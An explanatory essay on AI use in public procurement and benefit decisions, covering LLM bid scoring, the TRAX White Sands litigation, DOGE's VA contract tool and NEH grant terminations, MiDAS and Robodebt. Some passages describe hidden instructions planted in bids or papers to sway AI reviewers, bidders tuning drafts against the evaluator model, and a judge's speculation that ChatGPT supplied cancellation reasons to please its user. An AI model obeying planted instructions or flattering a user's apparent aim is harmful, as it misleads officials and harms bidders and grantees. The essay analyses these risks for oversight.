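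A current model can read a 600-page bid in minutes, which GPT-4 could not, and would probably do better on the same test. But a high average can hide poor results in close cases. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of bids, of which 80 have an obvious winner and 20 are close. If it agrees with the board on 95% of the obvious pairs and half of the close ones, it agrees on 76 + 10 = 86 pairs. An agency could truthfully advertise 86% agreement for a tool that predicts the board's choice no better than a coin toss when the bids are close, as they were for the bypass. A second human board might do no better on the close pairs, so the agency would need to test one before blaming the software.

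Zheng and colleagues did find that GPT-4's choice between answers of similar quality could depend on which it read first. When both answers came from the same chatbot, GPT-4 picked the same one in both orders only 65% of the time. An agency can deal with this by running each comparison in both orders and treating a reversal as a tie.

An agency can average a model's scores over many runs, but a consistent score may still be wrong. Suppose a model's quality scores for a bid vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose they are 3 points too high on average, because the model gives credit for a detailed timetable that the builder cannot keep. The average squared error of a single run is 9 + 4 = 13. Averaging 16 runs cuts the standard deviation to half a point and the average squared error to 9.25. The averaged score is still 3 points too high, and officials may trust it more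 because it varies so little.

Researchers could learn more by planting contradictions in old bids, such as a staffing plan that doesn't match the organisation chart, and counting how many the model and two boards that haven't seen the bids each find. The model may well find more, since people tire long before they reach page 600 of a bid.

### When bidders write with the same models

Bidders use language models too, and models tend to favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models rate summaries of news articles. The models scored their own summaries above those written by others, even where human raters saw no difference in quality. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more.

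Job applications are a closer match to bids, because the writer is trying to win something. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Candidates who used the evaluator's model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own.

A much smaller advantage could decide a road contract. In the bypass example, Bid B beat Bid A by 87.36 to 86.80. If A's builder had drafted its bid with the same model the agency uses for scoring, and gained one quality point as a result, A would have won with 87.40. This could happen without the builder or the agency doing anything improper or noticing the advantage.

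Removing the firms' names would not help, since the model's scores depend on the writing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that models gave higher ratings to text whose wording they could easily predict, whether or not they had written it. A small engineering firm that describes its drainage plan in clumsy but correct prose could therefore lose points to a rival whose plan is worse but more smoothly written. Polished writing also sways human evaluators, which is why firms hire bid writers. An agency could reduce the problem by using models from several developers, although these may share some of the same biases.

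A bidder can exploit a known model more deliberately by asking it to rate drafts and submitting the one it rates highest. Suppose a builder produces 20 drafts that describe the same plan equally well, and differences in wording give the model's quality scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points above average. After the 60% weighting, that adds about 2.2 points to the total, which is four times the gap between A and B. A bid consultant can guess what evaluators like, but could never test 20 drafts on the actual board. If every bidder did this, much of the advantage would cancel out, but the scores would be a less reliable measure of the plans.

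The crudest way to manipulate an AI evaluator is to put instructions in the bid. A language model receives the agency's instructions and the bidder's text together, and may treat a sentence in the bid as if the agency had written it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden messages in 17 research papers, some in white text or tiny print, that told AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. A builder could hide a similar line in an annex. Agencies can strip out invisible text, and newer models are less likely to follow planted instructions, but a visible sentence that calls the plan "outstanding under factor 2" is harder to classify as cheating.

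All this matters less when the software only points to something that an evaluator can look up, such as a missing safety certificate.

### The duty to judge and the duty to explain

Under section 15.308 of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the official who chooses the winner (the source selection authority, or SSA) may use reports that others prepare, but the decision "shall represent the SSA's independent judgment".

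The other duty comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against a transport agency that had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts without properly explaining why. An agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Congress applied the same standard to lawsuits over federal contracts, which go to the Court of Federal Claims. Losing bidders can also complain to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a watchdog that works for Congress.

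The FAR overhaul affects only the regulation, and its permanent text is still going through rulemaking. The first four proposed rules cover topics from competition requirements to protests, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*. The final wording of the duty in FAR 15.308 is therefore not settled, but an agency would still have to explain its choice because statute requires it. Lawyers commenting on the White Sands case in National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail* still treat independent judgement as the main test.

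Judges have never required the deciding official to do all the work. A 2019 ruling quoted in Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* held that the official need not duplicate the board's extensive analysis or document every detail. But other rulings have held that an official who merely "parrots back" the strengths and weaknesses of the bids has not done enough. She can accept the board's finding that Bid B has the better flood plan, but she must explain why the better plan is worth $4 million.

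### A longer record that nobody can defend

Jessica Tillipman, who runs the procurement law programme at George Washington University, imagines an official in an understaffed office with a deadline. An AI assistant rates the bids, writes up their strengths and weaknesses, and recommends a winner in a fifty-page report. The official sees no obvious errors and adopts the report as the agency's decision. When a losing bidder sues, the agency can produce tables and ratings, but nobody can explain why one difference between the bids counted for more than another.

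Procurement law has always rewarded thorough files, and AI can write them. Tillipman sees a paradox in this, since the record can grow longer while containing less human judgement. She does not object to software that summarises or organises bids, but she worries that officials under time pressure will let it replace their judgement instead of supporting it.

An official can't fully reconstruct a human board's reasoning either, but Tillipman thinks the board is different because the official can ask its members what they meant and send them back to reconsider. The vendor of a proprietary tool controls its design and training data, and the licence may keep the agency from seeing either. Cary Coglianese calls this "nested opacity", because the contract hides a technology that is already hard to understand. Tillipman fears that an agency will first give its reasons in court, after working backwards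 to defend a result that no official ever understood.

Officials can question a language model about its rating too, but its answers may not describe what produced the rating. If the vendor has updated the model since, the explanation will come from a different system than the one that rated the bid.

The contrast between boards and tools also depends on whether anyone asks the questions. An official who signs a board's report without reading it exercises no more judgement than one who does the same with a report from software. Tillipman also accepts that an official who uses AI can still meet the standard if she documents her own tradeoff and ties it to the announced criteria. If she confirms that B's flood plan says what the report claims, and gives her own reason for paying more, it hardly matters how the software found the passage. Checking the report's claims will not reveal what the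 software left out, so somebody still has to read at least part of the bids without it.

Tillipman proposes four conditions for an AI tool's output:

1. It gives reasons that a person can read.
2. It follows the criteria in the agency's invitation to bid.
3. It links each conclusion to the content of the bids.
4. Evaluators can question, revise, add to or reject it, and their changes reflect real judgement rather than cosmetic editing.

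Courts already require human boards to explain their ratings. Perry (2026), in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*, describes a January 2026 ruling in which the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order placed with LogiCore because the Army had not explained how the content of the bids led to their ratings. This failure can happen without AI. A language model could have written an explanation for every rating in a few minutes, but that would have fixed only the documentation.

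This is also why the first three conditions are weaker protection than they look. When officials had to write the explanations, a detailed one was some evidence that somebody had thought about the bids. A language model can produce reasons, use the right headings and cite page numbers whether or not anyone has thought about the bids. GAO and the courts defer to the agency's judgement, rather than re-evaluating the bids, if the record supports it reasonably well. They assume that someone at the agency made that judgement.

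So the fourth condition matters most, and a court can hardly tell from the final report alone whether it was met. The court would need the software's original output, to see what the officials changed, and some evidence of what they checked. An agency also needs a contract that lets it see how the tool applies the criteria. Tillipman doubts that agencies have the bargaining power to get such a contract, because they increasingly buy AI on the vendors' standard terms.

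A new GSA contract clause on AI helps only a little. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that vendors must supply documentation and testing methods on request, but these concern a list of "unbiased AI principles" aimed largely at ideological content. Vendors must also make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Neither requirement would show an official why a tool rated one staffing plan above another.

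### The White Sands contract

In May 2025, the Army invited bids for a contract to provide up to five and a half years of engineering support to the test centre at the White Sands range. The Army would pay the winner's costs plus a fixed fee. Three firms bid, including TRAX International, which does similar work at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground, and Southwest Range Services, the joint venture that already held the White Sands contract.

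The Army announced that quality would matter significantly more than price. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) gives the ratings that separated the two firms:

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |
| Management and staffing | 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 3 significant strengths |
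| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |

The deciding official judged that Southwest Range's technical advantages were worth $29.4 million more, and gave it the contract.

TRAX complained to GAO, disputing, among other things, a weakness the Army had found in its bid on continuity. The board had faulted TRAX for planning to reorganise the existing staff by mirroring the range's own structure. TRAX pointed out that its bid mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section. The Army conceded that assigning the weakness was a mistake but called it a "harmless error".

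GAO denied the protest on 14 May 2026. It agreed that the mistake had not deprived TRAX of a real chance of winning, because the deciding official had not relied on the weakness when he explained why Southwest Range was better. The weakness also fell under the less important of the two technical subfactors. GAO's decision does not mention AI.

By early August TRAX had taken the dispute to the Court of Federal Claims and asked it to make the Army evaluate the bids again. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) describes TRAX's claim that AI had hallucinated, or made things up, several times, making TRAX's bid look weaker than its rival's. According to Federal News Network, TRAX alleged in its complaint that a weakness attributed to its bid was a mistake, "a classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the board had checked.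 The Army said that the deciding official had not used AI. TRAX replied that the Army had refused to say whether the board had, and that the official had simply adopted the board's findings.

TRAX also argues that if software invented the weakness, it may also have produced the strengths that won Southwest Range the contract. The earlier GAO decision offers some evidence on this, because GAO compared several of the disputed strengths with the bids. For example, TRAX said that its rival had promised to keep only 97% of the existing staff, although the board had credited it with 100%. GAO found that 97% was the share kept at the start of the previous contract, in 2019, and that the new bid did aim to keep everyone. The strengths that GAO examined had support in the bids, whether a person or software first wrote them.

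The Army's account of its AI use changed during the lawsuit. The government first told the court that the board had seen only one AI report. Later declarations showed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had also gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board. The government still argued that the reports did not belong in the court's record, because officials had not used them and the analyst had produced them after the board finished.

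The court disagreed in a ruling that it reissued publicly on 22 September 2026. Officials had looked at the reports, which compared the actual bids, and their timing was doubtful. Several passages in the board's evaluation of the third bidder were nearly identical to the AI report on that firm, which suggested that the report had come first. The court held that the agency had considered the reports even if it hadn't relied on them, so TRAX was entitled to have them in the record.

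TRAX lost anyway. The strongest evidence of copying concerned a firm that was not suing, while the evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range overlapped very little with the AI reports. TRAX also could not trace any error in the disputed findings to the software. The court said that "more is needed" to show that the Army had improperly relied on AI.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The board gave TRAX a weakness it did not deserve | The Army admits this |
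| Officials received AI reports on live bids | Established in court |
| The board copied from the AI report on the third bidder | Likely, given the near-identical passages |
| AI invented the weakness in TRAX's evaluation | Alleged by TRAX, not proven |
| AI changed who won | Not proven |

The matching sentences suggest that some evaluators deferred to a tool that the government had called unusable, but they don't show that the evaluators would have written anything better themselves. A weakness wrongly attributed to a bid is equally ambiguous evidence, since a tired evaluator can misread a bid without any software.

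On 5 October, the judge issued an order asking for more information about the government's declarations in the case. Three days later, Lyskawa (2026) reported in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* that the judge had ordered four government lawyers to explain why they should not face sanctions for misrepresenting how the Army had used AI. This order does not itself impose a penalty.

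### AI use that nobody discloses

TRAX could at least examine the software's reports, because an analyst had produced them as part of an assigned test. An evaluator who pastes a bid into a chatbot may leave no record to examine. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) calls such unauthorised use "shadow AI". The practice may also give an outside company confidential details of the bidder's prices and methods.

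The article advises losing bidders to look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive phrasing, generic criticism and descriptions of things that aren't in their bids. It gives no figures on how often evaluators use AI, and these signs are weak evidence. Officials were writing that bids "lack sufficient detail" long before chatbots existed. Suppose evaluators secretly used AI in 20 of 100 competitions, and suspicious wording appeared in 60% of those evaluations and 30% of the rest. Then only 12 of the 36 suspicious evaluations, or a third, would involve AI.

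Bidders have few other ways to find out. Robles (2026) reports in *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* that the Defense Department increasingly uses AI in "high-impact" bid evaluations. White House guidance applies that label to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, and requires extra safeguards for it. A lawyer told Washington Technology to expect more lawsuits like TRAX's, but said misuse could be hard to prove if agencies don't report their tools as high-impact. An agency has a reason not to report a tool that way if it considers the tool merely advisory.

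The September ruling could make this worse. It brings an AI report into court if officials considered it during the evaluation, but it does not oblige agencies to keep every AI analysis. An official who tests a tool openly and files the results now runs a greater legal risk than one who uses a chatbot in secret. Banning AI would probably push more evaluators to use it secretly, especially when they are short of time. An approved tool that automatically saves each question and answer would give them less reason to hide their use of AI.

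Before the ruling, the contracting lawyer Ira Rushing told Federal News Network that agencies now had to prove a person had meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. The court required less than that and left TRAX to link the software to a specific error, although only the Army knew how the board had worked.

### The calls for a federal rule

No federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. On 27 October 2026, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* reported calls for one. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the federal buying rules, is already rewriting most of them as part of an overhaul.

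Alan Chvotkin, a contracts lawyer, had already suggested what a rule might contain when he commented on the TRAX suit. He wanted agencies to disclose in the invitation to bid whether they would use AI and for what, and later to show how people had validated its recommendations. He noted that bidders would care whether the software was only checking compliance or evaluating their proposals. Italy's procurement code already requires agencies to publish a list of their automated tools.

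An agency can disclose too much about its software. A bidder who knows the exact model can draft with it, or test 20 versions on it and submit the one it scores highest. An agency could avoid this by announcing beforehand what the software will do and naming the model only after the award, when losing bidders need to know.

A rule would also have to cover the evaluation board. The Army's assurance that the deciding official had not used AI did little to help TRAX, because the official worked from the board's findings. The most useful requirement may be that agencies keep the software's original reports, the instructions they gave it and the version of the model. At White Sands, the court learned more from the comparison between the AI reports and the board's final text than from the government's declarations.

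Requiring an official to certify that she had reviewed the AI's work would be easier to write into the rule, but she could sign without opening a single bid. Paperwork also has drawbacks. Carril found that simpler procedures slightly improved small American contracts, so the FAR Council would have good reason to exempt routine purchases and apply the full requirements to large best-value competitions like the one at White Sands.

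## Contracts cancelled and benefits stopped on a machine's judgement

TRAX sued over a contract it had hoped to win, but when an agency cancels a contract or stops a benefit, it takes away something people already rely on, and they often learn of it only afterwards. Agencies in the United States and Australia have made thousands of such decisions using software that made serious mistakes, though the mistakes did not always determine who lost their money.

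### Contracts marked "munchable"

In February 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to work with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office he had created a month earlier, to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts to review. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined DOGE on 17 March and the next day wrote a tool to sort the contracts. ProPublica (2025), an American investigative newsroom, obtained the tool's code and the contracts it flagged.

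The tool gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, which usually contain only summary information. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value, then used the same text to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. His instructions told it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to mark as munchable those for diversity programmes, various "soft services" and work that VA staff could easily do themselves. ProPublica found that the instructions left important terms vague and gave the model no information about how the VA works.

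The models were old and cheap even then. Lavingia said he had to use one the VA already had a contract for, although OpenAI had models that could process more than 50 times as much text.

Some of the mistakes were simple misreadings. The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct values were in a public database. At that price the contracts would have cost more than $37 billion in total, and a reader who saw the same figure 1,100 times should have become suspicious. In another case, the model found no information about a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients safely. It classified the work as administrative anyway and marked the contract "munchable".

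Other mistakes followed from the instructions. The model marked several internet service contracts because an internet connection is indeed several steps removed from treating a patient. A newer model could read the whole contract and would probably recognise the ceiling lifts, but it might still mark the internet service if "direct patient care" were the test. Lavingia believed that a colleague at DOGE had found an earlier version too cautious. The only corrections ProPublica found in the instructions dealt with contracts the model had failed to mark.

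### How many contracts did the VA cancel because of the tool?

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025 ProPublica had found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, or a little over 1%. The real number may be higher, because the VA had not published a reliable list of its cancellations. One of the cancelled contracts was for maintaining a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research, and another was for analysing blood samples.

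The tool cannot have caused many of the VA's contract cancellations. ProPublica reported that Democratic members of a Senate committee counted 655 cancellations. But on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia started work, the department had announced that it would cancel 585 contracts. The date appears in a letter that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King of the Senate Committee on Veterans’ Affairs (2025) sent to the VA's inspector general.

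The letter also describes an earlier list of more than 870 contracts. Doug Collins, the VA secretary, had said they paid for PowerPoint slides and meeting minutes. According to the senators, most were for services to veterans or support for the department's operations, including suicide prevention and radiology. After someone leaked the list, the department paused some cancellations and reduced the total to 585. Officials had therefore produced a careless list before Lavingia's tool existed, and outside attention had helped to correct it.

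Lavingia told ProPublica that the VA terminated no contracts "without human review". He said he had only given VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he said, adding that staff later corrected the misread values. The VA described careful reviews at several levels by the experts responsible for the contracts, senior leaders and contracting officials. But many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions.

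Some VA staff had very little time or space to defend a contract. One remembered having a few hours, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters, or about 40 words. Both accounts predate the tool, so they don't show how long reviewers spent on the contracts it flagged, but they suggest that human review at the VA that spring could be brief.

The department, which has nearly 500,000 employees, could have properly reviewed the flagged contracts. If each review took two hours, reviewing all 76,000 contracts in a month with 21 working days would take about 900 people, but reviewing the 2,000 flagged ones would take only 24. An agency can use flags from even a crude tool to decide what to read first, as it can with collusion alerts. The tool would still miss wasteful contracts whose opening pages looked harmless.

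In June 2025 the senators asked the inspector general to examine how the VA had used AI and how much its own experts had taken part in the decisions. Only a small number of contracts on Lavingia's list are known to have been cancelled. Reviewers may have rejected most of his tool's suggestions or not yet reached them, or the VA may not have disclosed other cancellations.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

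Much better records are available for the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, writers and museums, because two lawsuits forced the government to release them. In the first three days of April 2025, DOGE terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Grants differ legally from contracts, but the recipients had planned around them in much the same way, and some professors had taken a year's leave from teaching.

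A panel of experts, the agency's staff and an advisory council normally review an NEH grant before the chair approves it. The agency rarely terminated grants. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, could recall only a couple of terminations in about two decades, in cases where the recipient had broken the terms of the grant (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the federal judge's ruling in the two lawsuits).

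NEH staff began the review after the president ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". They rated every grant since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to these subjects. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March and soon took over the review. Neither had previous experience of government, grants or the humanities.

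Fox used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted 1,162 short descriptions from a spreadsheet, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief for three scholarly associations that sued. For each one, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh consulted the grant applications.

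Some of ChatGPT's answers were plainly wrong. It classified a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes as DEI, along with a project to digitise old medical books with folding paper flaps. Other answers were reasonable, given how broad the question was. It classified a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, an episode of anti-Black violence, as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. A better model would presumably have classified the plastics history correctly but still labelled the documentary as DEI.

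McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. This is speculation, and the words "at all" in Fox's question alone may explain many of the answers.

### A reviewer who objected

Congress gave the authority to approve grants to the NEH's chair. Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, received a finished spreadsheet with a short "DEI rationale" for each grant. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales, but he noticed that some did not support the DEI label. On 1 April he recommended that Fox spare those grants, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation, and Fox carried out most of the terminations the next day. DOGE staff wrote the termination notices and typed McDonald's signature at the bottom.

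McDonald and Wolfson could propose some grants to keep but, according to the brief, none related to DEI. They could try to save projects about the American Revolution, or ones whose cancellation would embarrass the administration. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived, including those for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

The process took 22 days. When McDonald seemed slow to agree, Fox wrote to him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and called the message a "time pressure tactic".

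ChatGPT's answers affected the outcome less than the publicity about them suggests. Fox combined them with the staff's own ratings to make a list of 1,057 DEI grants. He and Cavanaugh then presumed that the remaining grants from the Biden years, which neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, were wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. DOGE terminated 1,477 grants in all and kept about 40. Outside the DEI list, it terminated 420 of roughly 460 grants, so even a grant that ChatGPT had cleared was about 90% likely to be terminated.

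### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

1. DOGE chose grants because of the views they expressed, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.
2. It classified them by race, sex, religion and similar traits, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.
3. Congress had given DOGE no authority to terminate NEH grants.

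None of these grounds depends on the use of AI. Fox would still have violated the First Amendment if he had read every application himself and selected the same views for punishment, and DOGE would have lacked the authority to act on ChatGPT's answers even if they had contained no mistakes. The plaintiffs had also argued that terminating the grants without considering each one was arbitrary and capricious. That argument bears most directly on how carefully officials must check a tool's output, but it is not among the three grounds McMahon lists.

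Her most quoted remarks about AI answer one of the government's defences, that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. She replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project" (quoted in Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). An agency therefore cannot escape a constitutional claim by blaming its software. The remark does not settle how much checking the law requires of an official who has proper authority and a lawful aim.

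The government's first set of records contained only 27 documents, none of which showed that DOGE had used ChatGPT or keyword searches. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. As in the White Sands case, the use of AI became clear only because a court demanded better records.

The judgment permanently bars the government from enforcing the terminations and from giving the money to anyone else, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* notes that the judgment does not require immediate payment. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The appeal is still before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned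 Societies v. McDonald*.

On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar case from California, in which agencies had used keyword searches to find research grants to terminate. This left in place a preliminary decision that those terminations probably violated the First Amendment, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The refusal does not bind the Second Circuit.

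### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let its fraud system, MiDAS, make many of the decisions automatically. Contractors built MiDAS, and the agency began using it in October 2013. The system looked for discrepancies between what claimants had reported and other records, such as employers' wage reports.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of what happened next. MiDAS sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire with a ten-day deadline and automatically found them guilty of fraud if they did not reply. Many never saw the questions, because MiDAS had posted them to online accounts they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. The system also spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden wages. The penalty could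 be four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take it from people's wages and tax refunds.

The rule was bad even when the software applied it correctly. Fraud requires intent, and a missing reply is poor evidence of intent.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015:

| | Findings reviewed | Share wrong | Wrong findings (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
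| Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The error rate of 93% that Crootof and her co-authors cite for MiDAS comes from an earlier check of 22,427 automated findings.

Human involvement could have reduced errors by much more or much less than half. Suppose MiDAS made 100 accusations, of which 85 were wrong, and reviewers upheld all 15 correct ones. For 44% of the surviving accusations to be wrong, the reviewers must have let through about 12 false ones and stopped the other 73. Reviewers that effective are hard to reconcile with an agency that wrongly accused thousands of people after a human had looked at their cases. The cases that people handled were probably different from the start, for example because an employee had found specific evidence before opening them.

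The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people whose money it had wrongly taken.

### Robodebt

From 2016, Australia largely replaced a human check that had been working with an automated programme known as Robodebt. Previously, when tax records suggested that someone on benefits had earned more than they reported, staff investigated before demanding repayment, and could ask the person's employer for payslips. Robodebt instead divided the person's annual income by the 26 fortnights in a year, and used the average to calculate a debt unless the person could prove it wrong.

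Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits in the second half. Robodebt averages her income over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have left A$13,000 unreported. The resulting debt is false even though the tax figure and the arithmetic are correct.

Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, reports that Robodebt wrongly accused 450,000 people and links at least three suicides to it. A royal commission investigated the programme, and the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million in compensation.

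### Which of these failures would discretion have cured?

Automation bias is hard to find in these cases. McDonald doubted the rationales for ending NEH grants without knowing that a machine had written them. Fox and Cavanaugh accepted ChatGPT's "yes" answers without checking them, but usually terminated the grant even when the answer was "no". This looks more like selective adherence than automation bias. Nobody outside the VA knows how often its reviewers deferred to the label. Some of Michigan's reviewers may have trusted MiDAS too much, or they may have applied the same bad rule themselves.

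Policy Options describes a Canadian case in which the immigration department acknowledged using generative AI on an application for permanent residence. The department rejected the application because the woman's job duties did not match the experience she claimed, but the AI had made up those duties. An officer with the file could have found the mistake by reading what she had written, but more discretion would not have helped an officer who didn't read it.

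Discretion is almost useless without time to exercise it. A VA employee with a few hours and 255 characters could object to a cancellation but hardly explain what a hospital would lose. The haste was often a choice. Six people could have read the descriptions and main documents for all 1,477 terminated NEH grants in the 16 working days that DOGE took, at half an hour per grant. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE wanted to move quickly so that government employees could not drag their feet. A formal right to object would have changed little unless the terminations also had to wait for staff to answer.

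Discretion is most useful when the rule itself is flawed. An Australian official who could look at payslips and cancel the debt would have spared the woman in the example, and a Michigan official could have phoned someone who had not answered an online questionnaire. A VA official who knew that hospitals need the internet could have crossed those contracts off the list in seconds. But these officials would need the authority to depart from the rule. If they could only check whether the software had applied it correctly, they would approve every false debt with correct arithmetic.

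Changing the rule would usually be even better than having officials check each case. If Australia had stopped averaging incomes, it would have prevented the false debts all at once, whereas officials would have had to find them one at a time and would have missed some. Officials can also make a bad system worse through their own discrimination, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

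At the NEH, DOGE had largely settled the policy before it consulted the software. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". If he had kept the final say, he would probably have saved many of the grants his staff had rated "not applicable", and the objection that DOGE lacked authority would no longer have applied. But he had also told Fox that the agency was preparing to cancel the grants its own staff had flagged. Those terminations could have violated the First Amendment even if McDonald had reviewed each one himself, without AI and with plenty of time.

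Without the lawsuits, McDonald would have looked like the person who ended the grants, because the notices carried his signature, though he had not typed it. That would have put him in a moral crumple zone. The court established who had really made the decision, but too late for the finding to come within the original term of at least one grant. Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the plaintiffs, had an NEH grant to write a book about the theft of antiquities from a temple. The judgment came a week after the grant had been due to end on 30 April 2026.

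## What makes human review effective

Michael McDonald noticed that some of the reasons for ending humanities grants made no sense, but he could not make DOGE keep the grants. Officials who can change a result still have to notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested several ways to help reviewers do this, mostly on students and online workers. Warnings and reminders of personal responsibility, which cost almost nothing and appeal to lawmakers, have had mixed results.

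### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to make meals healthier by swapping an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the advice. These obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The designs that reduced overreliance most were the ones people liked least, and they helped mainly those who enjoy thinking hard.

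Recording a judgement before seeing the software's advice also lets an agency check later whether the advice changed it. An evaluator who switched from a right answer to a wrong one relied on the software too much, while one who kept a wrong answer despite a correct suggestion relied on it too little. Without the first answer, the agency cannot distinguish either evaluator from one who never looked at the advice.

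Requiring somebody to read the bid without the software uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. This makes sense for judging a flood plan, but it would mostly add work for finding a safety certificate.

### Making the advice cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check. Explanations that took a lot of effort to follow helped less. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for a right answer, although the accuracy bonus in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues had no consistent effect.

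In bid evaluation, a link to the right page serves the same purpose as an easy explanation, though it doesn't help with errors of omission. Suppose the software lists 40 findings. If each one links to the passage behind it and takes two minutes to check, an evaluator needs 80 minutes. If she has to search for each passage and takes 15 minutes, she needs ten hours and will probably leave most of the findings unchecked.

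### Warnings and responsibility

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two much cheaper measures. They gave 93 people, most of them students in Austria, a dashboard that rated ten applicants for each of two jobs. Participants had up to ten minutes per job to pick the best five. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title.

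One group read only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that group members should check the relevant information. The third read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
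| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more on some measures, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. They rated their own decisions more highly, partly because the questionnaire asked how thoroughly they had checked. The responsibility reminder had no significant effect on checking or accuracy. Most participants already got at least four choices right, which left little room for improvement, and with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

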